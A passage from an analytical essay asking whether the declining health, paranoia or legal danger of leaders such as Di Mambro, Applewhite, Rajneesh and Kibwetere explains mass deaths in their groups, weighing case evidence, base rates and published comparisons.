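Money made the problem worse. A few wealthy members had given hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some millions, mainly to pay for "life centres", farms where members could survive the catastrophe they expected. The leaders spent part of it on travel and on supporting members who had no income. In 1993 a wave of French members resigned after finding that their donations had paid for improvements to Di Mambro's house. Two members in Geneva resigned by open letter in February 1994, complaining that the life centres did not exist. Several big donors wanted their money back,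 and some threatened to go public if they were refused.

In a letter of 10 December 1993, a Swiss officer of the order told Di Mambro that influential former members were talking about embezzlement and that people now said Zurich was pure fantasy. He wrote that he had long ignored rumours of faked visions, but the evidence was growing, and he would be upset to learn that he had knelt before an illusion. He still promised to keep working for the order as long as Di Mambro needed him. He became one of the murder victims of October 1994, just when he was preparing to move away from his home on a farm.

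Di Mambro took the criticism as treason. On the spring 1994 tape he denied enriching himself, saying he would be leaving everything behind, and promised to leave only ashes to "the bastards who have betrayed us". His first victims were Tony Dutoit, his wife Nicki and their baby son. Dutoit had built the apparitions and then told other members how they worked, and Nicki had had the baby against Di Mambro's instructions. Wessinger reports that Di Mambro regarded the boy as the Antichrist and as a threat to his own daughter Emmanuelle, whom he was raising as the messiah of the coming age. Followers stabbed all three to death in Quebec on 30 September 1994.

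These murders are the clearest case of Di Mambro's state of mind affecting who died. He killed the Dutoits because of an exposed fraud and a baby, neither of which was related to his kidney problems or his supposed cancer.

### From surviving the catastrophe to leaving the earth

The order originally planned to survive the coming upheavals. In 1984 it moved part of its operations to Canada on the advice of Jacques Breyer, a French occultist who expected the Toronto area to suffer less than other places. In 1986 it published two volumes called *Survivre à l'An 2000* ("Survival beyond the Year 2000"). The second was a practical manual that listed provisions to store and gave advice on nuclear, bacteriological and chemical warfare, along with first aid instructions.

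By 1994 the leaders were teaching that the earth was finished and that the elect should return to their true home in the stars. Walliss dates this change to after Jouret's conviction, when defections and police attention made survival on earth look hopeless. He acknowledges that the order's teaching had always included the idea of escaping the physical world.

Mayer gives earlier dates. Several witnesses told the police that Di Mambro began to speak of a "transit" in 1990 or 1991. He compared it to passing through a mirror and suggested that a flying saucer might come to collect the faithful. Most members thought this meant rescue, or just a move away from Geneva. One woman who asked what it meant was told not to worry, because they would all leave together without noticing. By February 1993, someone in the leadership had written the first known text explaining the departure. The writer may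 have known about the Quebec investigation, which opened on 2 February, but Mayer concludes that the order's legal trouble strengthened a plan that already existed.

The transit idea therefore appeared at about the same time as Elie's revelations, at least two years before Jouret's conviction. Di Mambro had strong reasons to want a new doctrine in 1990. If the life centres were never going to be built, a teaching that made them unnecessary would have suited him. Nobody has shown that he thought this way, and he probably still believed in his mission, but the timing fits the exposure of his fraud better than it fits Jouret's disgrace.

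The new teaching hardened between 24 December 1993 and 17 January 1994, when the inner circle received five messages, supposedly from "the Lady of Heaven", telling them to cut their ties to the earth and stop trying to save anyone else. The leaders also announced that the "Elder Brothers" of the Rosicrucian order, the hidden guides of humanity, had left the planet on 6 January 1994, which opened the way for the Solar Temple to follow.

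### The last summer

In his final year, Di Mambro and his wife Jocelyne also became convinced that the authorities were closing in on them. The threat was real, but smaller than they believed. Di Mambro had received three payments of 100,000 dollars in Australia in October 1993. The Australian police asked the French about him, and a French financial squad opened an inquiry. The French authorities then delayed renewing Jocelyne's passport. On 25 August 1994 her lawyer in Montreal wrote that he would no longer represent her and warned her to take the French police investigation very seriously.

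Five days later, someone at the order's chalets in Salvan, Switzerland, wrote to the French interior minister, accusing him of trying to destroy the order. Another text on Jocelyne's computer claimed that all their cars contained trackers and listening devices and that their file was the most important in the world. Investigators later found no sign that any police force had been watching the group in that period.

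The lawyer's letter is one of the few dated events that might explain why the deaths occurred in early October. The leaders do not seem to have fixed the date long in advance. Jocelyne had prepared monthly instructions for members up to May 1995. On 24 September 1994 the leaders launched a successor organization, the Rosicrucian Alliance, at a meeting of a hundred people in Avignon. Many of those attending thought they were making a new start.

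Eleven days later, forty-eight people were dead in Switzerland and five in Quebec. A Swiss magistrate judged that only about fifteen of them had killed themselves, about thirty had been lured to a ritual and shot, and seven had been executed as traitors. Di Mambro and Jouret died at Salvan with the inner circle.

Mayer traces the decision mainly to dissent inside the order. He doubts that less publicity would have prevented the deaths, because by then Di Mambro could not bear being questioned. In Mayer's account, paranoia mattered much more than physical illness, but it was a reaction to a crisis of charismatic authority that Di Mambro had brought on himself.

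### Deaths after the leaders had gone

Shortly after the winter solstice of 1995, sixteen more members, three of them children, died in a forest clearing in the Vercors, near Grenoble. Two of the dead, a French police officer and an immigration inspector, had apparently shot the other fourteen and set fire to the bodies. Five more people died in a house in Saint-Casimir, Quebec, on 22 March 1997, while three teenagers there survived. Wessinger writes that the adults spared the teenagers, but the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Order of the Solar Temple* reports that they refused to take part. The teenagers later told investigators that the adults had died willingly.

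Some of the people who died in 1995 had been shaken by the shootings of 1994. But according to Mayer, survivors in the core group soon persuaded one another that the dead had sacrificed themselves to save the planet's consciousness and prepare the way for others. Some were disappointed that nobody had invited them. Shortly before his death, Jouret had told a small gathering that if the leaders passed to a higher level, everyone below them would move up a step. A witness who reported this to the police died in the Vercors.

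The leaders had hoped that others would follow. According to CDAMM's *Order of the Solar Temple*, their farewell letters urged receptive readers to escape the apocalypse and join them. Some people did so fourteen months later, and others two and a half years later. After the Quebec deaths, Maclean's (1997) reported that police had seen no sign of danger, though they thought as many as forty people in the province still had links to the order.

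The strong form of the claim fails for these twenty-one people, because they had no living leader whose health, fear or legal trouble could have pushed them. Even if they were copying an act that Di Mambro's decline had set off, belief and example were enough for them to repeat it without him. Journalists were also pursuing the survivors and publishing conspiracy theories about them, and Mayer finds it hard to tell how much this contributed.

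### Nettles's death in 1985

Heaven's Gate had two leaders for its first thirteen years. Applewhite, a former music professor, met Bonnie Lu Nettles, a nurse, in Houston in 1972. They decided that they were the two witnesses in the Book of Revelation, who are killed and rise again. They called themselves Do and Ti, after the musical notes. They taught followers to give up family, sex and possessions so that their human bodies would change into eternal, genderless ones, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. A spacecraft would then physically carry them to the "Next Level", their name for heaven.

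In 1983 doctors removed one of Nettles's eyes because of cancer. The disease spread to her liver, and she died in a Dallas hospital in June 1985. She had left her body behind, which contradicted what she and Applewhite had taught. Applewhite responded that students were growing a second body, made of different matter, alongside the first. By the 1990s he taught that the human body was only a "vehicle" that the soul could discard before boarding the spacecraft.

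A real and fatal disease therefore changed the group's doctrine in a way that later made suicide acceptable. But no members killed themselves when Nettles died, and the group continued for another twelve years. Some members left, and by 1993 only about twenty-five remained. According to Wessinger, people who left usually still believed the teachings but doubted they could keep up the group's monastic discipline. Those who stayed still had Applewhite, who they believed could take them to the Next Level himself.

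### The cancer that was not there

Applewhite's health began to worsen in the early 1990s. He delegated more work to his students and talked of becoming a "professor emeritus". Former members said he had told them he was dying of liver cancer, according to Deseret News' *Cult leader suffered from heart disease*. *Leader's health tied to deaths* (Seipel, 1997), written days after the bodies were found, reported that CNN and *Time* were attributing the suicides to this belief, and that *Newsweek* thought he might have had only six months to live.

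The autopsy did not support Applewhite's account of his illness. Brian Blackbourne, the San Diego County medical examiner, told reporters that he had inspected Applewhite's organs and found no sign of cancer or any other terminal disease (Los Angeles Times, 1997). An inspection by eye can miss a small tumour, but it would be unlikely to miss a liver cancer that was about to kill a man.

Applewhite did have narrowed coronary arteries. Wessinger calls the condition severe, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coroner Confirms Cult Death Causes*, Blackbourne described it in his final report as common in men of sixty-five and thought it might have hastened Applewhite's death from drugs, alcohol and suffocation. It is unclear whether Applewhite knew about it. If no doctor had examined him, chest pain would have been the only clue.

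It is harder to tell whether Applewhite believed he had cancer, because the evidence is what he told his followers. He could have invented the disease to hurry them, but he seems more likely to have believed it, since he died with them and had nothing to gain by lying. He had also watched Nettles die of a cancer that reached her liver, and may well have mistaken ordinary symptoms of ageing for the same disease. In these accounts, no doctor has come forward to say they diagnosed him.

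### Why his death mattered to his followers

Most religious groups can expect to outlive their founder, but Applewhite taught his students that theirs could not. He said they were branches that had to be grafted onto a living representative of the Next Level, as he had been grafted onto Nettles, and that no other representative would come for about two thousand years. Wessinger compares him with Hindu gurus, whose disciples depend on them just as completely but who normally choose a successor before they die, which Applewhite's doctrine did not allow.

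In a farewell statement, a member called Glnody wrote that once Applewhite had gone to join Nettles, "there is nothing left here on the face of the Earth for me". Glnody believed that staying behind would put the graft at risk, and expected the other students to feel the same. Glnody also wanted to leave by choice, as proof of love for the Next Level, instead of waiting for the body to give out.

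In the passages Wessinger quotes, Glnody writes about Applewhite's departure but never mentions cancer. A heart attack or old age would have posed the same problem. Another member, Srrody, described the earlier death of Nettles, the group's other leader, as "a real wake-up call" because it showed that the teachers' bodies might fail before they had taught their students everything.

These statements date from before the deaths, but they may leave out private doubts because they are public declarations by people who had practised thinking alike for years. Thirty of the thirty-eight followers who died with Applewhite had joined in the 1970s, so many had spent most of their adult lives preparing to leave Earth with him.

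Other pressures also pushed the group toward suicide. When it began recruiting again in the 1990s, hecklers interrupted its meetings. In 1994 Applewhite discussed with his followers whether they might have to kill their bodies. In 1995 the group posted its message on the internet and received mostly ridicule, which it took as the signal to begin preparing to go "home". It later timed the suicides to the Hale–Bopp comet, because members believed that Nettles was travelling behind it in a spacecraft.

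The comet's role in the suicides is hard to separate from that of Applewhite's health. In 1994 the group gathered on a pier in Santa Monica to wait for a spacecraft, and its members did not kill themselves when none appeared. In March 1997 they killed themselves without waiting to see whether one would come. Applewhite's belief that he was dying may account for some of the difference, since a leader who expects to die soon cannot risk another failed pickup. But nobody has dated the belief precisely, and by 1997 the group had had three more years to get used to the idea of suicide.

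As in the Solar Temple, the suicides continued after the leader's death. On 6 May 1997, two believers who had stayed behind when Applewhite left, Wayne Cooke and Chuck Humphrey, tried to follow the group, using the same method and wearing the same clothes. Cooke died, but Humphrey survived, spent several months distributing the group's writings and tapes, and killed himself in February 1998. Glnody had thought that staying behind would endanger a student's graft, but the two men evidently believed that they could still catch up.

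### Disease and belief in disease

Although Di Mambro was the sicker man, his illness is the weaker explanation. His followers had no need to fear that his death would strand them. He was training Emmanuelle as a messiah, although at twelve she was becoming unruly, and a new organization was ready to carry on the order's work. Farewell letters gave outsiders instructions for following later. As far as the documents show, humiliation and a belief that traitors surrounded him pushed him towards death.

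Applewhite did not have cancer, but his followers had a reason to act on the belief that he did, because they thought his death would close their way to heaven. The autopsy did find arterial disease, but it is not known to have influenced anyone, probably because nobody knew about it. Nettles did have cancer, and it changed the group's doctrine because her followers had to explain her death.

A leader's belief that he was ill was not enough to trigger the deaths either. Di Mambro also seems to have thought he had cancer, but there is no sign that his followers acted sooner because of it. A leader's medical record is therefore weak evidence of whether his illness caused a group's deaths. What his followers knew about the illness, and what they thought would happen to them when he died, are much better evidence.

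## Leaders who declined without mass violence

Jones, Asahara, Koresh, Di Mambro and Applewhite are famous because people around them died, so their histories cannot show whether a leader's decline makes killing more likely. To test that, a researcher would have to start with leaders who were sick, drugged, facing arrest or paranoid and count how many of their groups went on to kill, which nobody seems to have done.

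### How much depends on the missing number

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service cited a figure of roughly 400 doomsday groups in 1999. As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose that only the six groups that Walliss compares turned violent, and that four of those six had a leader who was ill or believed he was (Jones, Asahara, Di Mambro and Applewhite). The overall rate of violence would then be 6 in 400, or 1.5 per cent.

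The chance of violence when a leader is ill is the number of violent groups with ill leaders, four, divided by the number of ill leaders in all groups, including the 394 peaceful ones. If a quarter of the 394 peaceful leaders were ill, that adds 98.5 leaders, so the chance is 4/102.5, about 3.9 per cent, and illness would be a useful warning sign. If 60 per cent were ill, the chance is 4/240.4, about 1.7 per cent, and illness would barely help the police predict violence.

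| Share of the 394 peaceful leaders who were ill | Ill leaders in all 400 groups | Chance of violence if the leader is ill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.4 | 9.2% |
| 25% | 102.5 | 3.9% |
| 60% | 240.4 | 1.7% |
| 80% | 319.2 | 1.3% |

If two-thirds of the peaceful leaders were ill, the same proportion as among the violent ones, illness is not a warning sign. Even in the top row of the table, more than nine in ten groups with an ill leader never kill anyone.

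Nobody knows which row is most accurate, but there are reasons to suspect a high figure. Asahara counts as ill here on little more than a husky voice and rumours. By that standard, a large share of any 394 people would qualify, especially if many were as old as Di Mambro or Applewhite. Investigators also examined the violent leaders much more closely. Pathologists autopsied Jones and Applewhite because of how they died, but leaders who die of natural causes seldom get autopsies.

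The figure of 400 is also questionable because it covers only groups that expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. Peoples Temple had been gone for two decades by then, and the Ugandan deaths came three months after the agency finished its report. A proper count would include every doomsday group that existed between 1978 and 2000, which would lower all the percentages. Researchers would still need to know what share of peaceful leaders were ill.

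### Four leaders who declined

Four well-documented leaders deteriorated badly without their followers dying or killing in large numbers. People still got hurt in each case.

| Leader and group | What declined | Harm that followed | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Dederich, Synanon | Relapsed into drinking after his wife's death | Beatings; attempted murder of a lawyer | Members, in a conspiracy that included him |
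| Rajneesh, Oregon commune | Chronic illness; reported drug use | 751 people poisoned; murder plots | His secretary and her circle |
| L. Ron Hubbard, Scientology | Fear of enemies; legal danger; poor health | Burglary and espionage; framing of a journalist | An internal office that his wife supervised |
| Amy Carlson, Love Has Won | Alcohol, anorexia and silver poisoning | Her own death | Carlson and the followers who nursed her |

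Dederich, a former alcoholic, founded Synanon in California in 1958 as a residential programme for drug addicts. By the mid-1970s the group called itself a religion. His wife Betty died in 1977. That year he pressed male members to have vasectomies and pregnant women to have abortions, and then had married couples separate and take new partners. By late 1978 he was drinking again after about two decades sober.

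In September 1978 attackers beat a former member, Phil Ritter, so badly that he nearly died. On 10 October two members cut the rattle off a rattlesnake and put the snake in the letterbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had just won a large judgment against Synanon. The snake bit him, and he survived. When police came to arrest Dederich in Arizona that December, two weeks after the deaths at Jonestown, they found him drunk. In 1980 he pleaded no contest to conspiracy to commit murder, and the judge gave him probation, partly because of his poor health.

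Dederich's drinking is a poor explanation for Synanon's violence. The group had abandoned its early ban on violence years before he relapsed, and members had already beaten outsiders. Police also seized recordings in which Dederich talked of breaking lawyers' legs. His relapse may have made him more reckless, but he was already hostile to critics. If Morantz had died and Dederich's followers had then turned on themselves, every account of the group's violence would probably still mention his drinking.

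Rajneesh, an Indian guru later known as Osho, moved to a ranch in Oregon in 1981. He had diabetes, asthma and back trouble, and he stopped speaking in public for more than three years. His dentist gave him nitrous oxide, and he dictated several books while under its influence. Former aides later alleged that he also took a lot of Valium. His secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, saw him in private, relayed his wishes and ran the commune.

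Sheela directed the crimes. In the autumn of 1984 her circle contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in the nearby town of The Dalles with salmonella, to test a way of keeping local voters at home on election day. The attack made 751 people ill, and 45 needed hospital treatment, but nobody died. The group also plotted to kill the US attorney for Oregon and bugged Rajneesh's rooms. In July 1985 one of them injected Rajneesh's doctor with adrenaline and nearly killed him. Sheela claimed that the doctor had agreed to get drugs for Rajneesh in case Rajneesh chose to die.

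Sheela fled to Europe in September 1985, and Rajneesh publicly accused her and invited the police in. She pleaded guilty to attempted murder and the poisonings, while Rajneesh was convicted only of immigration offences. How much he knew remains disputed, because one follower told investigators that Sheela had played her circle a recording in which he approved of killing. If he did approve, his illness is less of an excuse. Either way, Sheela planned the attacks when she was healthy, energetic and in her thirties, and the motive was to win a county election.

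Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology, most resembles Jones and Asahara in his suspicion of the outside world. In the 1950s he wrote to the FBI repeatedly about communists and other enemies, and an agent noted on one letter that he seemed mentally ill. Writers who never examined him have called him antisocial, manic-depressive or paranoid. From 1980 he lived in hiding, fearing lawsuits and prosecution, and he died of a stroke in 1986.

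*Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the crimes of Scientology's Guardian's Office, which L. Ron Hubbard set up in 1966 to protect the church. Its members tried to get the journalist Paulette Cooper jailed or committed to an institution after she wrote a critical book. In 1977 the FBI seized 48,000 documents from the church, and prosecutors later indicted eleven officials, including Hubbard's wife, Mary Sue. The thesis suggests that church leaders did not know what the office was doing, which is hard to believe because Mary Sue Hubbard supervised it and prosecutors named her husband as an unindicted co-conspirator. Although Hubbard was suspicious, the Guardians stole files and ruined reputations but did not stockpile poison.

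Amy Carlson's case is the closest to Applewhite's. She led Love Has Won, a small group based in Colorado that recruited online. Her followers called her "Mother God" and believed she was absorbing humanity's suffering and that beings in spaceships would come for her. By 2021 she was emaciated and could not walk, and her skin had turned blue-grey from colloidal silver, a suspension of silver particles that the group sold as a remedy. She died that April, aged forty-five. According to the autopsy, she died from alcohol abuse, anorexia and long-term use of the silver.

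Carlson's followers drove her body back to Colorado, wrapped it in a sleeping bag and decorated it with fairy lights. Police found it there, mummified. Prosecutors charged several followers with abusing a corpse but later dropped the case. The group split into smaller ones that kept preaching online. Although Carlson had been visibly dying and the group believed in rescue by spacecraft, there was no collective suicide, and she was the only one who died. Her followers thought she could keep guiding them after her death, whereas Applewhite's students thought they would lose their way to heaven if they stayed behind.

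Neither these four leaders nor the famous five are a random sample. The four are well documented because their groups ended up in court or in the news, so studying them probably makes declining leaders look more harmful than they are. A guru who drank himself to death while his followers drifted away would be much harder to find. As far as the record shows, none of the four had taught followers that they should die together, and this difference from the violent groups could matter more than the leader's health.

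### The Ugandan case

The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God is the opposite case, because hundreds of its members died without any established decline in the person who ran it. The rumour that Joseph Kibwetere had AIDS is weak evidence. Batte's *Kanungu Massacre* describes an epidemic that was wiping out whole families in Uganda in the 1980s, so neighbours could easily have suspected the disease in anyone who looked ill. But there is better testimony that he was seriously ill with something.

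Monitor's *How Mwerinde, Kataribabo ran doomsday cult with an iron fist* reports that from about 1997 he had diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness. He wrote to his family asking to come home to die and to bring fellow believers to nurse him, but they refused to have the believers in the house. The letter is the most useful evidence because he wrote it before outsiders were looking for signs of danger, although the newspaper relies on a researcher's account of it. A childhood friend of Credonia Mwerinde, the movement's prophet, told investigators that he looked very sickly when she last saw him, in February 1999.

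Kibwetere may have died before the fire of 17 March 2000. In *Kibwetere Died In 1999* (Mujuni, 2001), his wife Theresa said that he died on 26 July 1999 after a long mental illness. She said the leaders buried him at night in the garden of Dominic Kataribabo, a fellow leader and former Catholic priest, and planted sugar cane over the grave. She had left the movement in 1992, so she was presumably repeating what others had told her. She was still asking the police to dig up the body. *Kibwetere died Oct-Dec 1999?* (Rugyendo, 2000) reported that police were investigating whether his death had triggered the secret killings.

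The order of events allows for Kibwetere's death to have caused the murders, but his place in the movement makes this unlikely. The Uganda Human Rights Commission's *The Kanungu Massacre* (2002), which draws on interviews with former members, relatives and officials, concludes that Mwerinde held the most power. The leaders used Kibwetere as a "trade mark" because he had been a well-known politician and school supervisor. Followers called Mwerinde "Programmer" and fell face down when she arrived. When Kibwetere died, Kataribabo took over as bishop, according to the Monitor. Some former members speculated that Mwerinde had killed Kibwetere because she thought he had HIV, which would make his death one of the murders rather than their cause.

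Nobody has reported that Mwerinde was ill, addicted or facing arrest. She was violent, but had been for a long time. The commission heard that she had burnt an unfaithful husband's belongings before 1979, and that in the early 1990s she had other people's clothes burnt and beat Kibwetere's daughter in front of him. Kataribabo, who was sixty-four according to The Citizen Report's *The Kibwetere Cult killings* (2022), seems to have been in full control of himself. He rented a house in Kampala and had a grave dug in the compound, where police later found fifty-five bodies. He used the soil to fill potholes in the local roads, and his neighbours liked him for it.

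The leaders also seem to have been well organized in their last weeks. By the commission's figures, searchers dug up 444 bodies at four houses away from the headquarters, and some of the dead had been strangled. Kataribabo signed a contract to sell his house to a nephew on 11 March. Two days later, the members at another site left for Kanungu after selling their land. The leaders had also deposited the title deeds of the headquarters with the police. One member, a former army officer, left his brother a letter saying he was joining the others before the "Ark" closed.

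*Beyond Religio-Cultural Violence* (Katumusiime, 2023) instead attributes the violence to Uganda's regulation and criminalization of religious movements. A district commissioner refused to support the movement's registration in 1994 and closed its school. But the Uganda Human Rights Commission found that his successors were friendlier, and the movement registered as a non-governmental organization in 1997. A former assistant commissioner travelled to Kanungu on the day of the fire because the leaders were giving him a farewell party. State hostility may explain why the movement hid so much, but it had eased by the time of the killings. The failed prophecies and members' demands for their money back came closer to the killings, and witnesses described them.

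Whether the Ugandan movement had an "ill leader" depends on whether the term includes a sick figurehead or only the person who gives the orders. If a figurehead counts, five of the six violent groups had an ill leader, rather than four. In the illustration above, this raises the chance of violence when a leader is ill from 3.9 to 4.8 per cent if a quarter of peaceful leaders were ill, and from 1.7 to 2.1 per cent if 60 per cent were. A coder would have to choose a definition before looking at the outcomes.

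### What a coded comparison measured

Taylor and Struve did compare violent groups with peaceful ones. They took fifty-two post-war movements from two university databases, eight of them violent, and scored each from 0 to 5 on ten attributes. They used Aum Shinrikyo, the Branch Davidians, Peoples Temple and Scientology as yardsticks. Average scores differed significantly between violent and peaceful groups on eight attributes:

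| Attribute | Violent groups | Peaceful groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic denouements | 4.00 | 0.11 |
| Strict rules and high commitment | 3.88 | 0.93 |
| Apocalyptic teachings | 3.75 | 0.82 |
| Isolation | 3.63 | 0.75 |
| Supernaturalism | 4.13 | 1.75 |
| Group fragility | 2.88 | 0.52 |
| Charismatic leader | 4.25 | 2.05 |
| Leader's absolute authority | 3.13 | 1.18 |

State repression and novelty of teaching made no significant difference.

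The leader's health is not among the ten factors the thesis scores. The thesis mentions Jones's ill health once, while explaining group fragility, but the fragility score measures members leaving. Paranoia counts only toward the charismatic leadership score, which combines it with grandiosity, so a sober, healthy egotist could score the same as a drugged, frightened one. The repression score partly covers legal jeopardy, but it rates pressure on the group, not danger to its leader. The thesis therefore neither supports nor undermines the claim that a leader's decline predicts violence.

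The paper's scoring is subjective, as its authors admit, and they knew which groups had killed when they scored them. They gave Asahara, Jones and Koresh the top mark for charisma partly because the men's "increasing paranoia eventually led to their demise". The attribute that best separates violent groups from peaceful ones is a "dramatic denouement". This is hardly surprising, because the term means that a group under pressure acts out violently.

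Taylor and Struve then used software to group movements with similar scores, trying several cut-offs until the violent ones clustered together. One cluster held all eight violent groups and seven of the forty-four peaceful ones. They concluded that a new movement in such a cluster has at least a 50 per cent chance of becoming violent. But violent groups made up 15 per cent of their sample, about ten times the share in the Canadian illustration. If the 394 peaceful doomsday groups in that illustration landed in the cluster at the same rate as the peaceful groups in the sample, about sixty-three would join the six violent ones, and the chance would fall to about 9 per cent. Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because doomsday groups would score higher than average on apocalyptic teaching and so land in the cluster more often.

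How outcomes are coded matters as much. The thesis lists Synanon as nonviolent despite the rattlesnake attack. It also lists the Children of God as nonviolent, although its founder, David Berg, a heavy drinker who governed by letter from hiding, encouraged the sexual abuse of children. Rajneesh's movement is not in the sample. Researchers would find very little violence around declining leaders if they counted only mass death, and much more if they also counted attempted murder or child abuse.

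### How an official warning list treats health

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service lists five early-warning signs, the last of which is a struggle for leadership. Doubts about the leader's health are only one example of that sign, though the document's Solar Temple example might suggest a larger role. A sick leader whom followers still trusted, such as Asahara, would not show this sign. The one-page checklist at the end of the document includes only "struggle for leadership", without mentioning health. Neither the list nor the checklist includes drug dependence.

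Most of the other signs were also present in the comparison groups. Rajneesh's followers moved to a remote ranch and broke the law on a large scale, and Dederich's rhetoric had become openly violent. An analyst using the list would have had good reason to worry about both groups, but neither became another Jonestown. The Ugandan movement would have been harder to identify. Its leaders kept their members silent, paid their taxes and stayed on good terms with officials, and few outsiders could have known that Kibwetere was ill. Neighbours did notice that the movement was selling its cattle for a third of their value or less, but no item on the list covers such sales.

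## How a leader's decline becomes a group's act

A leader who is drunk or frightened can hurt the people within his reach. Roch Thériault, who ran a small commune in Canada, operated on followers while he was drunk and cut off one follower's arm. A mass death needs many people's cooperation, so a leader's decline can cause one only by changing what other people do. Writers on these groups have proposed several links between the two, and each has a case that supports it and a case that does not fit:

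| Proposed link | Case that fits best | Case that resists |
|---|---|---|
| Followers think their salvation ends with the leader's life | Applewhite | Carlson |
| The leader raises the stakes to restore his authority | Di Mambro | Koresh |
| Nobody tells the leader he is wrong | Asahara | Di Mambro |
| Aides act in the leader's place | Jones | Koresh |
| Followers come to share the leader's fears | Jones | Di Mambro |
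| The leader gambles to escape punishment | Asahara | Jones |

### Salvation tied to the leader's life

In 1995 Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony, two American scholars of new religions, argued that apocalyptic groups are most likely to turn violent under messianic leaders who identify the fate of humankind with "their own personal vicissitudes" (quoted in Dawson). A leader who thinks this way will see his own tumour or court summons as a sign that the end of the world is near.

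For a group to act on its leader's belief, his followers must also accept that their fate depends on his. Applewhite's students wrote before they died that they accepted this. Walliss adds that they thought of Earth as a classroom where they learned to give up human attachments before returning to the Next Level. Because they believed that only Applewhite could take them there, his health limited how long they could wait, and suicide was a way to leave in time.

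Amy Carlson's followers faced no such deadline, because they expected her to go on guiding them after her death.

Asahara is a more doubtful example. He kept bringing forward the date of his predicted war until it fell in the year the police came for him, which makes it look as if he had confused his own troubles with the world's. But he also had reason to hurry because his plan to avert the war depended on Aum meeting its recruitment target by 1993, and by 1990 it had found less than two per cent of the renunciants it needed.

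Robbins, quoted by Walliss, later added a psychoanalytic version, in which a narcissistic leader may see his followers as extensions of himself and so be readier to sacrifice them in a drama about his own end. The American guru Frederick Lenz may be an example. In early 1998, after becoming paranoid, he persuaded a student who was also his lover to take a drug overdose with him. Lenz drowned and she survived. There was no mass death among his many other students, so a leader's wish to take people with him does not by itself explain a collective suicide.

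### Raising the stakes

Dawson's explanation starts with doubts about the leader rather than with his health. Dawson thinks the leaders of the violent groups grew insecure and frustrated as their authority weakened, and passed those feelings on to their followers by changing the group's beliefs and purpose.

The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements and Violence* lists ways leaders keep control. They may change the doctrine, demand more sacrifice, create a crisis or suppress dissent, all of which make followers more dependent on the leader. These methods can also make the group less stable. Some members leave when the demands increase, which raises new doubts, and the leader has to ask still more of a smaller and more committed group.

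A leader's illness or drug habit can start this process by giving followers a reason to doubt him. But leaders can deal with doubt without violence. Walliss points out that most groups survive such crises by reinterpreting them. They take a public rebuff as proof that outsiders are corrupt, and explain a failed prophecy as a test of faith or a disaster that their prayers postponed. A sick or drugged leader might have less patience and ingenuity for such explanations and turn to threats instead, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

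Di Mambro is the best example of a leader who escalated, because his doctrine became deadlier as exposure and defections weakened his authority. But his illness is undated, so his case does not show that poor health weakened his authority. Jones, by contrast, first proposed suicide while he was still managing an expanding church.

Koresh raised his demands when his authority was growing. In 1989, after rebuilding the community's membership and finances, he taught that he had to father children with women and underage girls at Mount Carmel, including other men's wives, to create a new spiritual lineage. Members left, and some joined relatives in complaining to the press and the authorities. The doctrine helped put Koresh in legal danger, and there is no sign that he introduced it to fix an existing problem.

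Dawson allows that success can be as dangerous as failure. As a group grows, its leader becomes more distant from ordinary members, who can then imagine him as greater than he is. He may come to share their view and overestimate what violence can achieve. This pattern fits Aum better than the small, stable community at Mount Carmel. Aum's guru had thousands of followers when he predicted his own election victory.

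### Nobody to contradict him

In his 2002 chapter *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements*, Robbins cautions that charismatic leadership, apocalyptic beliefs and close control of members' lives may be necessary for spectacular violence but are not sufficient, because many peaceful movements have them too.

In Robbins's account, as Walliss summarizes it, a charismatic leader is freer to act on impulse than an official, who has to follow rules, or a traditional ruler, who has to respect custom or at least pretend to. He may also have no friend who will tell him an idea is bad, and may come to rely on the admiration of uncritical devotees. The defection of a senior aide then hurts him badly, and over time he may become more extreme, unbalanced and paranoid.

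In this account, the group helps cause the leader's decline, which then endangers the group. Leaders also contribute to their own isolation. According to *New Religious Movements and Violence*, many withdraw from their followers to preserve an air of mystery, and so lose touch with opinion inside and outside the movement.

Asahara's disciples fit Robbins's description best, because they competed for his favour and suggested people for him to kill. At Jonestown, honest advice sometimes worked. Jones calmed down after his telephone call with Goodlett in 1977, but the leaders ignored their lawyer, Garry, when he told them he could find no conspiracy.

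Di Mambro received plenty of honest feedback, including the Swiss officer's letter, but treated his critics as traitors. Koresh argued with FBI negotiators for seven weeks. Robbins's claim may still hold for advice from people the leader trusts, but researchers would then need to know whom he trusted, which is hard to establish after everyone involved has died.

### Aides who act in the leader's place

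Maaga's study of Jonestown is the fullest account of aides taking over from a failing leader. She argues that Jones's aides hid his condition, which would have kept members loyal to a leader who was no longer the man they had followed. Separately, she argues that the aides governed in his place and carried out an order he might have withdrawn.

Jones's aides hid his drug use in California, but in Guyana residents could see and hear his condition. Most obeyed him anyway, so concealment cannot explain the deaths.

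Robbins's psychoanalytic argument gives some support to the claim that the aides acted for Jones. He thinks followers project their own aims onto a charismatic leader and can misread where he is leading them. Aides who had privately concluded that Jonestown was finished might have mistaken a speech that Jones meant as another loyalty test for a final decision. This is possible, but it adds speculation about the aides' minds to Maaga's speculation about Jones's.

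There is better evidence that an aide, Ma Anand Sheela, ran a campaign of violence at Rajneesh's commune in Oregon. But her opportunity came from Rajneesh's public silence, and she would have had it even if he had been healthy.

Koresh did not need anyone to act for him, since he was apparently still giving instructions on the last morning.

Leaders also have a motive to blame their aides, as Asahara did at his trial, while relatives and former members sometimes want to protect the aides. Testimony about who was in charge is therefore more reliable when it dates from before the deaths. One example is Annie Moore's letter about trying to get Jones to sleep, which shows that she was managing him but not that she was deciding for him.

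### Fears that followers come to share

Psychiatrists have long described cases in which one person takes on another's delusion, traditionally called *folie à deux*. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed this as shared psychotic disorder, in which a dominant person has the delusion first and a second person adopts it. According to the manual, the second person's belief tends to fade once the two are apart. The fifth edition, published in 2013, dropped the separate diagnosis but kept a category for delusional symptoms in the partner of someone with delusional disorder.

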